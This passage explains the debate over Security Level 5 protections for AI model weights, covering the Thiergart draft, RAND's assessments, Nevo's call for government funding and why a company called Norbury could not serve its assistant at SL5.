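Thiergart and colleagues want AI companies to start immediately on the slowest parts of SL5, because they expect shielded buildings, secure chips and staff-vetting programmes to take years. They want companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page about the group behind the draft, sets the aim of activating SL5 within three to six months of deciding to do so. The group thinks that without such preparation, AI will probably automate AI research before any company reaches SL5.

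If a secure building takes three years to finish, a company that waits until its model is dangerous enough to need one will spend three years without it. The case for starting early therefore holds even if today's models don't need that much protection. It is strongest for chips, because a chip maker has to include security features before it finishes the design, and a customer can't add them later.

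Others think such measures would be more than the threat requires. RAND's experts ranged from thinking SL3 was enough against every attacker to thinking no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by the most capable states. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a few tens at most, a limit that Norbury's fifty might already exceed, while others thought cutting access that far was unnecessary or impractical.

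A separate objection is that companies can't reach SL5 alone. RAND judged it impossible in 2024 and expected companies to need help from national security agencies. Private employers can't investigate applicants as thoroughly as a government can, and Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting could ever be sufficient. They also note that some American states may restrict the employee monitoring that the draft requires.

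In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, lead author on RAND's report, argues that the market won't pay for this level of security either, because a company bears only part of the harm from a successful attack. If a foreign state plants a backdoor for use in a future war, for example, the company's profits don't suffer in peacetime. Competitors can also move faster by spending less on security. Nevo proposes that the US government fund research, develop better screening for AI staff and build highly secure data centres, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, starting with small prototypes.

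Nevo's case for public money is persuasive if the main threat is a foreign state, since companies don't normally pay for national defence. A government data centre might reduce the risk from each person through better vetting, but it would also add new contractors and officials who have to be trusted.

Norbury couldn't adopt the draft standard for its current service, because the draft forbids any connection between the SL5 network and outside networks, and Norbury's customers reach the assistant over the internet. RAND also concluded that serving a public model at SL5 would need more research. If the laboratory built an SL5 facility for its own copy of the weights but licensed the same weights to Norbury, a thief would only have to attack Norbury. The laboratory would therefore have to keep the models that need SL5 inside the facility and license only models whose theft it could tolerate.
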